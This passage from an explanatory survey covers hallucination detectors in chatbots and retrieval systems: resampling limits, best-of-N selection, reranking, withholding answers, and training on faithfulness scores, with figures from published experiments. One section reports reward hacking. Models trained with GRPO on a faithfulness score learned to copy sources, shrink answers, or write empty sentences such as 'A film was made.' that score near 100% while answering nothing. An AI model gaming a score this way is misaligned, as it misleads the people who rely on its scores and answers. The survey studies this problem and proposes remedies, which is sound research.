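The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose instead that the detector is consistent, catching every hallucination on 81% of questions and none on the other 19%. Its overall sensitivity is still 0.81. Retrying now leaves only 2.0% of answers wrong, slightly better than withholding, because once the detector catches a hallucination on a question, it also catches any later ones on that question. A real detector is probably somewhere in between. It may well react the same way if the chatbot invents the same 30-day deadline again, but it could miss a different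 invention. And if the detector misses more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, retrying may leave more than 5.4% of answers wrong.

### The limit on resampling

However many attempts the program makes, it can't do better than the accuracy of the answers that pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, state this as a bound. On any one task, the accuracy of resampling is at most

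P(correct | passes the verifier),

and for a set of tasks the limit is the average of this number. It follows that a weak model with unlimited attempts can't match a single attempt by a strong model if the strong model's accuracy is above the weak model's limit. In the example above the limit is 94.6%, so a chatbot that is faithful 95% of the time with no detector would beat one that retries forever.

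Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on one benchmark and 50 on another. Programs by weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger set, and several models had an accuracy limit below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs by strong models are harder to catch, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of their passing programs is wrong.

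They also asked how many attempts are worth making if computing is free but a wrong answer does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and giving up scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. In a simplified model with easy and hard tasks, like the example above, a 10-point penalty made it best for almost every language model not to try at all.

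By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer from a chatbot does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when fewer than 1/(1 + c) of the answers that pass on that attempt are wrong. With c = 4, the cutoff is 20%, so in the example the second attempt is worthwhile (8.5% of passing answers are wrong) and the third is not (24%). A developer can estimate these percentages by checking a sample of the answers that passed on each attempt.

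### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection always shows something, so the detector's job is to rank the candidates. If the chatbot hallucinates on a question with probability q and the candidates are independent, at least one of N is faithful with probability

1 − q^N.

A perfect detector would reach this figure. On a hard question with q = 0.82, the figure rises from 18% with one candidate to 63% with five and 86% with ten.

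Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what an imperfect detector achieves. With two candidates, the share of faithful answers rises by

q(1 − q)(2A − 1),

where A is the detector's AUROC for answers to that question. With A = 0.9, the hard questions in the example go from 18% faithful to 30%, and the error rate on easy questions drops from 2% to 0.4%. Across all questions, the best of two candidates brings the error rate from 10% down to 7.4%.

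A published AUROC is likely to be too high for this formula. Pooling answers to many questions inflates it, as does pooling answers from several models, because the detector gets credit for telling hard questions from easy ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. On a benchmark of software bugs, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 over the pooled data and 0.75 within a single bug.

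With more candidates, the winner depends less on how the detector scores typical answers and more on its very highest scores. Suppose that half of the chatbot's answers to some question are hallucinated. The detector scores every faithful answer between 0.8 and 0.9. It scores 97% of the hallucinated ones below 0.8, but the other 3% imitate the wording of the policy so well that they score above 0.9. The AUROC is 0.97, which is excellent. Here is how often best-of-N shows a faithful answer:

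| Candidates (N) | Faithful answer shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 16 | 79% |
| 32 | 62% |
| 100 | 22% |

Adding candidates helps at first because at least one is likely to be faithful. With too many, it hurts, because a single hallucination that fools the detector is enough to produce a wrong answer. With 46 or more candidates, picking at random would work better. The same detector works well if the program instead retries until an answer passes a threshold of 0.8. Only 2.9% of the answers it shows are then wrong.

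Dorner and colleagues prove when such a decline is possible. On a single question, best-of-N can get worse with larger N only if the detector's ROC curve, which plots the share of faithful answers that pass against the share of hallucinated ones that pass at each threshold, isn't concave. This means that over some range, answers with higher scores are less likely to be faithful, as they are above 0.9 in the example. Otherwise, accuracy never falls as N grows, but it can level off well below 100%. Suppose a faithful answer is 20 times as likely as a hallucinated one to get a score near the very top. On a hard question, the odds of faithful to hallucinated then improve from 18:82 to at most 360:82, so about 19% of the selected answers are still hallucinated. Retrying with an ever stricter threshold approaches the same limit. Dorner and colleagues also show that two detectors can perform almost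 identically with three candidates and very differently with a hundred, so results at small N don't determine this limit.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), estimates where the decline begins. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the scores follow normal distributions, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Correct answers usually have the higher mean, so they win at first. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, their maximum grows faster and catches up at about

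n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

For example, if correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.8 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a model and a maths or coding problem. Correct answers had a higher mean score, and wrong answers had a larger spread for most of the reward models, so the conditions for a decline seem to be common.

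Combining best-of-N with withholding doesn't remove the problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses hard prompts, where good answers are rare and the winner may pass the threshold even though it is bad. In the extreme case, the source can't answer the question and every candidate is hallucinated. If the detector has a sensitivity of 0.81 and its misses are independent, at least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − 0.81^N. The program then shows a hallucination 19% of the time with one candidate, 57% with four and 81% with eight.

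### Selecting more cautiously

The simplest remedy is to keep N small, but researchers have proposed several others. Yano and colleagues estimate n* while generating candidates, without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treat the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and stop if the lower one is wider and the number of candidates has reached n*. Where plain best-of-N got worse with more candidates, this rule was more accurate and needed fewer candidates. But it never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is poor below that, so it is little use to a support chatbot that generates four or eight.

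Regularized selection limits how far the program can favour high scores. One version chooses at random among the top quarter of candidates instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example where 3% of hallucinations fool the detector, this version would show a wrong answer about 6% of the time with many candidates, compared with 78% for the best of 100. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a related method, which applies a penalty when selection raises an answer's probability under the original model by more than a set factor. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats a typical one in a head-to-head comparison. By that measure, plain best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, but it can deteriorate if N is too large. They prove that their version is also optimal and doesn't deteriorate.

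The right amount of caution may vary from prompt to prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust it according to how the candidates' scores are distributed near the maximum. Their method follows the scores closely if very high ones are rare, and more cautiously if many answers are bunched at the top, where they expect the scores to be least reliable.

Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score. They tested this with a small Llama model on GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and BigBench-Hard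 (varied reasoning tasks), having trained the network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

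The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer.

That might not work for hallucinations. If the chatbot usually adds a 30-day deadline, the answer with the deadline is the typical one, and a penalty on unusual answers would favour it. These remedies also can't account for anything the detector doesn't measure, and a candidate may win just because it copies the source. For a chatbot with a handful of candidates, the decline at large N is probably a smaller problem than questions where every candidate is wrong.

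### When a second detector helps

A developer could also add a second detector and show an answer only if both pass it. If the two made independent errors and each had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87, a hallucinated answer would get past both 3.6% of the time. The residual rate would fall from 2.4% to 0.5%, while the share of answers withheld would rise from 20% to 32%.

Independence is a lot to ask, because a subtle error that fools one detector is likely to fool another. What matters is how the second detector does on the 19 hallucinated answers per 1,000 that the first one missed. Suppose it flags 13% of the faithful answers that passed the first detector:

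| Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches | Residual rate |
|---|---|
| 81% (independent errors) | 0.5% |
| 30% | 1.9% |
| 13% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 2.7% |

Among the answers that passed the first detector, the second detector must flag a larger share of the hallucinated ones than of the faithful ones to lower the residual rate. If it flags none of the hallucinated ones, it raises the rate slightly, because it removes only faithful answers. Even when it helps, the developer should compare it with a stricter threshold on the first detector, which also lowers the residual rate but withholds more answers.

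LLM judges' errors can be far from independent. In Iyengar's data, eight judges assessed a Llama model's answers to the MATH-500 problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent and all wrong answers equally convincing, six or more judges would have accepted only about 15% of them.

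Iyengar then replaced the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine. Majority voting is less strict than requiring every detector to pass an answer, so it can let more errors through. Iyengar proves that extra votes make the accepted answers to a question less accurate if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, the acceptance rate rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.05, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.03. The extra votes barely changed final accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

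The number of judges is therefore a poor guide to how much they help, and the same eight judges helped on one set of questions but not on another. Detectors that work in different ways seem more likely to make different errors, which may be why Rathmayr and colleagues gained from combining a probe with a token-level classifier. A developer deciding whether to add a second detector has to test it on hallucinations the first one missed, which are rare because the first detector is meant to catch them. At a residual rate of 2.4%, the developer would have to check about 2,100 answers by hand to find 50.

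## Experiments that choose among candidate answers

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether an entailment classifier could choose more faithful summaries of news stories. Their summarization model produced 100 candidates for each story, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers checked the results for 100 stories and found errors in 26 of the summarization model's own first choices and 29 of the classifier's choices.

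Later detectors did better, but how much better depends heavily on whether people or other detectors checked the answers. Choosing among candidates can also change answers in ways that a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

### Reranking with an entailment classifier

For each sentence of a summary, Falke and colleagues' program found the story sentence most likely to entail it. The summary's score was the average of these probabilities:

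score = (1/n) × Σ_j max_d N(d, s_j),

where s_1 to s_n are the summary's sentences, d is any sentence of the story, and N(d, s_j) is the probability that d entails s_j.

Three extra errors in 100 summaries are weak evidence that selection did harm. The classifier replaced a wrong summary with a correct one for 11 stories and did the reverse for 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, these results make a large benefit unlikely.

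Falke and colleagues had already compared five classifiers on 107 other stories. Each story had five candidates, with at least one correct and at least one wrong, so a perfect classifier would have chosen a correct one every time.

| Summary chosen by | Wrong summaries | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization model | 42.1% | – | – |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
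| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

BERT removed a third of the errors, but it wasn't available when the researchers ran the final test. The test that failed therefore used ESIM, which had barely helped in the easier setting. Going from five candidates to 100 may also have made the results worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong summary to get a very high score.

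Falke and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did poorly because they had learned from general-purpose sentence pairs, which look little like news stories, and because they tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. For example, one story reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after he died. A candidate summary wrongly said that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Nearly all of the summary's words come from the story, and all five classifiers gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT scored the correct alternative higher, at 99%.

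Given 373 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence about the same content, ESIM ranked the incorrect one higher 32% of the time, while crowdworkers did so 16% of the time.

### Better metrics and lookahead

Wan and colleagues replaced the general-purpose classifier with metrics designed for summaries. Their summarization model was BART, which predates ChatGPT. They used beam search, which keeps the ten likeliest partial summaries at each step and ends with ten complete ones, and ranked those ten by

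0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91.

FactCC is a classifier trained to spot factual errors. DAE checks the grammatical links between words and counts errors. BS-Fact measures how closely the words of the summary match words in the source. QuestEval generates questions about the two texts and compares the answers. Wan and colleagues set the weights of these metrics by linear regression on human judgments of faithfulness. DAE's weight is negative because it counts errors.

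They combined four metrics because choosing by a single one tends to improve that metric more than the others. The table shows the results on XSum, a collection of news stories with one-sentence summaries. The last column gives the share of summaries in which a majority of three crowdworkers found no factual error, out of 200 summaries rated per method.

| Method | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE errors (lower is better) | QuestEval (higher is better) | Fully faithful, human raters |
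|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 43.5% |
| Best of ten by FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 | not rated |
| Best of ten by all four metrics | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 49.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 23.4 | 50.0 | 39.2 | 56.5% |

Choosing answers by their FactCC score almost doubled that score but left the other metrics unchanged. A company that used the same detector to select answers and to evaluate them could report a similar improvement even if its answers were no more faithful.

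The combined metric did better, but the FactCC score still overstated the improvement, rising by 17 points while the share of summaries that people rated fully faithful rose by 6. With 200 summaries per method, a 6-point difference could be due to chance. Lookahead hardly changed the FactCC score but raised the human rating by 13 points, a difference less likely to be due to chance. FactCC measured faithfulness poorly on this kind of summary. On a separate set of human judgments, its correlation with ratings of XSum summaries was only 0.07, compared with 0.31 for the combined metric.

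Lookahead, the steering method described earlier, adds w times the faithfulness score of a finished draft to the model's own score for the next token. Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact as the faithfulness score. To save time, they considered only the five most likely tokens at each step and had the model generate one draft for each. They set w to 55 for XSum after trying values from 5 to 55.

Lookahead probably does better than reranking because it has more options to choose from. If all ten finished summaries contain the same invented detail, reranking has to pick one that includes it, whereas lookahead can avoid the detail before the model writes it. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers scored only the unfinished text, without the drafts.

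On CNN/DM, a collection of longer news summaries, raters found 98.0% of the beam-search summaries fully faithful, which left almost no room for improvement. With either reranking or lookahead, the figure was 98.5%, a difference of one summary in 200. Reranking still raised the FactCC score from 84 to 90.

Lookahead didn't achieve its gains by leaving out content. Other raters picked the most and least informative of five summaries of each article. For XSum, lookahead's share of "most informative" votes exceeded its share of "least informative" votes by 18 points, compared with 2 points for beam search and 1 for reranking. But lookahead was slow, taking 3 seconds per XSum summary, compared with 0.39 seconds for writing one summary with no search and 0.77 for reranking by BS-Fact alone. A second model trained on lookahead's output took 0.49 seconds and kept about half of the reduction in DAE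 errors.

### Agreement among candidates

A program can also use the other candidates as evidence. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, rank 16 summaries by

w × (agreement with other summaries) + (1 − w) × (support from the source),

after putting both scores on the same scale. The agreement score is the average result of comparing a candidate with 64 other summaries by the same model, using an entailment-based metric called MENLI. In the main experiments w is 0.75, so agreement counts for more than the source does.

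Which method looks best depends on the metric. The table shows averages for three older summarization models on CNN/DM, with randomly sampled candidates. FENICE was the source-support score used for selection. FIZZ also checks a summary against the source but was not used for selection. The MENLI column shows how the summaries compare with ones written by people.

| Selection by | FIZZ | MENLI entailment |
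|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 4.5 |
| Source support only | 55.8 | 6.0 |
| Source support and agreement | 52.4 | 10.4 |

Each method scored best on the kind of measurement it had used to select answers. Soetedjo and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, and people preferred the summaries from the combined method. This is better evidence that agreement helps, although preferring a summary isn't the same as checking every claim in it against the source. Like the consistency checks described earlier, agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

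LLM judges can compare candidates directly instead of scoring them one at a time. In *MAMM-Refine* (2025), a group of agents running on different language models picked the most faithful of two or three summaries. The group's largest gains came with two candidates, where accuracy improved by 7.7% on one dataset of transcripts and 3.2% on another. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that LLMs are better at comparing pairs than at choosing from longer lists.

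### Choosing between two chatbots' answers

The RAGTruth paper reports a test closer to ordinary chatbot use, in which people labeled the hallucinations in every candidate response. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to mark hallucinated spans, then used it to choose between two models' responses to each of 450 tasks. Under one rule, they showed the response with fewer flagged spans and broke ties at random. Under a stricter rule, they showed only responses with no flagged spans and left the task unanswered if neither response qualified. The table gives the share of shown responses that contained a hallucination, according to the human labels.

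| Candidates from | Random choice | Fewer flagged spans | No flagged spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | 52.4% of 450 | 41.1% of 450 | 19.3% of 328 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 9.8% of 450 | 5.6% of 450 | 4.8% of 448 |

For the two weaker models, most of the drop to 19.3% comes from withholding answers rather than choosing between them. Apart from random tie-breaks, the two rules show the same response whenever at least one response has no flagged spans. The first rule showed about 185 hallucinated responses, and the stricter one about 63. The difference of 122 equals the number of tasks the stricter rule left unanswered, so when the detector flagged both responses, nearly every response the first rule showed was hallucinated.

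Even a perfect detector couldn't have lowered the hallucination rate much below 41% just by choosing between the two models' responses. The models hallucinated on 51.8% and 57.6% of the tasks. If their errors were independent, both would have hallucinated on about 30% of tasks, and choosing between their responses wouldn't have helped on those. The real overlap was probably larger, because some RAGTruth tasks are much harder than others.

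Selection worked better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because one of them usually gave a faithful response. The number of hallucinated responses fell from 44 to 25, and the program left only two tasks unanswered even under the stricter rule.

This is stronger evidence than the metric scores in the summarization experiments because it uses human labels. But later reviewers found many hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators had missed, so the true rate after selection was probably above 5.6%. The detector was also trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels. If the annotators regularly overlooked some kind of error, the detector would tend to miss it too, and the test would count responses containing it as faithful.

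### Choosing a few words at a time

*Lookback Lens* applies selection during writing, as described earlier. In the main experiments, the program chose among eight continuations of eight tokens each. The classifier works from a number called the lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new),

where A_source is the average attention weight on the tokens the model was given and A_new is the average on the tokens it has already written. A low ratio means that the model is relying more on its own text. Llama-2-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 1,024 attention heads, the components that assign these weights. The classifier combines the ratios from all of them, averaged over the eight tokens.

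The researchers trained the classifier on summaries of CNN/DM stories and then used it on other data. The XSum scores in the table are based on GPT-4o's judgments of the summaries. The score for Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, is the share of answers that contained a reference answer.

| Continuations chosen by | XSum summaries judged correct | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 49.0% | 71.2% |
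| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| Large entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% |
| Small entailment model | 44.1% | 72.5% |
| Probe on layer 28 activations | 48.9% | 73.0% |

Using the attention-based classifier to choose among candidate summaries reduced the number of hallucinated XSum summaries from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. GPT-4o judged the summaries and had also labelled the classifier's training data, so selection might have favoured whatever GPT-4o tends to accept. But the large entailment model did just as well with about 731,000 training examples from other sources, and in a small check, people agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

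The small entailment model made the XSum summaries worse, as ESIM may have done for Falke and colleagues. Its detection score didn't predict this. On short pieces of Natural Questions answers, its AUROC was 0.65 and the large entailment model's was 0.62, yet the large model was the better selector on that dataset. As the theory of best-of-two selection predicts, a detector's AUROC over a mixture of questions doesn't determine how well it chooses between two continuations of the same answer.

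Selection didn't reduce general quality in a small test on multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 gave the answers an average of 5.10 out of 10 both with and without the attention-based classifier. The method requires the chatbot to write about eight times as much text as it shows and the developer to have access to the model's attention weights.

### Selection favours copying

An answer can get a high faithfulness score by repeating the source word for word. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this with four open models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They sampled eight answers to each question and scored each answer by the share of its sentences that a MiniCheck model classified as supported. They called a sentence copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the retrieved passages, and authored otherwise.

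Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. If the detector supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, the answer's score is

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n.

Writing ρ for the copied share, n_c/n, turns this into

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

The score can therefore rise because the model's own sentences are better supported (a higher s_a) or because a larger share of the answer's sentences are copied (a higher ρ). On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the detector marked 95.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's copied sentences and 84.7% of its authored ones as supported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences from one in five to four in five raises the expected score from 0.87 to 0.94, although the model's own sentences are no better supported.

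Pham and colleagues found the same pattern for all four models on all four datasets they sampled. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more tended to score higher. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers also increased copying in every case, but they don't report by how much, so the effect could be small.

It is reasonable for the detector to favour copied sentences, at least for faithfulness. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contain an error, compared with 12.2% of authored ones. A shop may want its support chatbot to quote the refund policy exactly, and Pham and colleagues accept that some applications call for quotation.

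However, a copied passage may not answer the question. When a customer asks about a kettle, the chatbot has to say whether the general policy applies to her case. That requires words that aren't in the policy, which makes the detector more likely to flag the answer. Pham and colleagues cite work by Liu, Zhang and Liang on AI search engines, in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

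In the summarization experiments, the trade-off between faithfulness and originality was mild. Wan and colleagues measured how much of each XSum summary was in original wording. Compared with beam search alone, lookahead raised the share of fully faithful summaries by 30% in relative terms, while originality fell by 7%. When they made originality a quarter of the lookahead score and BS-Fact the rest, the summaries became more original and only slightly less faithful.

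### Training on the detector's score

Selection can only choose from answers that the model already writes. Training on the same score changes what the model writes, so it shows what happens when the pressure towards high scores is much stronger. Pham and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The program samples eight answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA:

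| Training | Faithfulness score | Words copied | Length in words | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| On the score alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for changing the model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Exact match is the share of the reference's short answers that appear in the model's answer. Training on the faithfulness score alone made that score almost perfect, but the answers shrank to 14 words and contained far fewer of the requested facts. In 81% of the answers, the model had written no sentence of its own.

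Each penalty replaced one problem with another. The penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour kept copying at its original level, but the model declined more than twice as many questions and wrote shorter answers. With the penalty for copying, the model declined most questions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the score alone, scored well in another way, often writing sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its faithfulness score was 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%.

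Using several detectors doesn't necessarily prevent the loss of detail. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes a summarization model trained to do well on more than one faithfulness metric. ChatGPT preferred the summaries of a model trained in the ordinary way on human-written summaries. The researchers concluded from ChatGPT's reasons that their own model had dropped some details to reduce the risk of errors, although they describe those details as unnecessary.

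The training results show that an answer can score near 100% while being much less useful. A chatbot that chooses among eight candidates by score alone can pick such an answer if one is among them. It would start giving 14-word answers only if the candidates already included them.

### Giving credit only for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to score sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests:

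- It is not copied from the passages.
- The detector doesn't find it supported by the question alone. This rules out "The song was released." as an answer to a question about a song.
- The detector gives a probability above 0.5 that the passages support it.

For a sentence that passes the first two tests, the credit is

φ(p) = max{0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5},

where p is the probability of support. The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.49 at p = 0.7, and 1 at p = 1, so the model gains by writing sentences that the detector is surer of.

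The program then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the eight answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same score, so training can reinforce a copied or empty sentence because the sentences around it scored well. With sentence-level credit, a sentence with no credit always ranks last, so training never makes it more likely.

The researchers trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets. An LLM judge that had no role in training checked the authored sentences. The share it rejected fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, with a median reduction of 38%. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, according to a different detector. The models also copied less in every combination. Qwen3.5-9B's exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its original level.

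Human annotators confirmed part of this result. They checked one authored sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 questions, and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after. In 75 comparisons of whole answers from all four models, they preferred the trained version 22 times and the original 12 times, and called the rest ties.

The new method also raised the plain faithfulness score, from an average of 83.5% over the 20 combinations to 90.6%. Training on the score plus a penalty for changing the model raised it further, to 92.7%. But when two LLM judges compared whole answers from the two methods, both preferred the new method's answers, which won about 56% of the time with ties counted as half.

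The first two tests could also help a program choose among finished answers. They would need only a text comparison and one extra detector run for each authored sentence. But Pham and colleagues tried them only in training, so no one has measured how much copying they would prevent in selection or whether the chosen answers would contain more errors.

The method also gives no credit for declining to answer, a weakness that would matter in a support chatbot. As a result, the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined because the passages lacked the answer. On 181 such questions, an LLM judge preferred the refusals to the new answers, which won only 32% of the time.

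## Experiments that withhold answers or delete claims

In experiments, withholding flagged answers or deleting flagged claims has lowered the share of wrong answers that users would see, sometimes by a lot. It has also removed correct text, in several cases about half or more.

### Risk-coverage curves

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually also lowers the risk, which here means the share of shown answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from best supported to worst, and the wrong ones are in fourth, eighth and tenth place:

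| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| Top 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

The risk can rise when the program drops a correct answer, as it does here with the ninth. A perfect detector would put the wrong answers last and reach zero risk at 70% coverage. With random scores, the risk would stay at about 30% on average, no matter how few answers the program showed. Unlike an AUROC, the curve also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, so a curve measured on one chatbot doesn't apply to a better or worse one.

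### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, measured an early curve of this kind. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, answers questions from Google search results and backs each answer with a word-for-word quote. They trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared. GopherCite generates many candidates and shows the one with the highest reward score, or "I don't know" if that score is below a threshold. Human raters counted an answer as good if it was a reasonable reply and the quote was enough to support it.

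On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, 80% of the answers were good when GopherCite answered everything. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, about 90% were good. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the share rose from 67% to about 80% at the same coverage. Here is what those percentages mean for 100 questions of each kind:

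| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, shown | 63 | 7 |
| Factual questions, withheld | 17 | 13 |
| Explanations, shown | 56 | 14 |
| Explanations, withheld | 11 | 19 |

Of the factual answers that GopherCite withheld, 43% were bad, compared with 10% of those it showed. The reward model was therefore far better than chance at deciding what to withhold, although more than half of the withheld answers were good. It also did better than withholding answers whenever the language model gave them a probability below a threshold.

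Much of GopherCite's improvement came from selecting among candidate answers. With one candidate per factual question, 50% of the answers were good. Picking the best of 64 raised this to 80% before GopherCite withheld any answers.

The raters and the reward model saw only the quote, not the rest of the page, so a misleading quote could pass. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Withholding unsupported answers wouldn't remove this one, because the quote supports it in a way.

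### Stopping when the model invents a name

Obeso and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with their real-time probes, which score each token for the risk that it belongs to an invented name, date or citation. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the program stopped the answer and returned "I don't know" instead. The test used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered from memory, with no source.

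The paper reports how many questions each model attempted and how many of those attempts were correct. From these figures one can work out what happened to 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
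| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |

The probes removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too large for real use.

Even after losing so many correct answers, Llama-3.3-70B was still wrong on half of the questions it answered, while GopherCite was wrong on only 10% of the factual questions it answered, mainly because the models started from very different error rates. Before withholding, Llama gave more than two wrong answers for every correct one, while GopherCite gave four good answers for every bad one. Withholding multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 0.38 with Llama's probe and by 0.44 with GopherCite's reward model, so the probe improved the odds slightly more. In the extreme case, Qwen's probe removed 87% of the wrong answers, but 89%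 of the answers Qwen still gave were wrong.

SimpleQA answers are short, and stopping at the first suspicious token would probably discard more correct text in long ones. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe caught 72% of invented entities at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of real ones. If an answer contains ten real names and dates and the false alarms are independent, at least one false alarm would stop it 65% of the time. Deleting or marking only the flagged words would avoid this, but Obeso and colleagues didn't test that.

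The labels for long answers are also imperfect. The LLM that supplied them agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The best probes also change the chatbot a little, because they come with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the language model to make hallucinations easier to detect. Training the adapters without a penalty for drifting from the original model made the chatbot worse. GPT-4.1 rated the altered Llama-3.1-8B's answers above the original's only 36% of the time. With the penalty, the figure was 53%, and detection was almost as good. The SimpleQA test used probes trained with the penalty.

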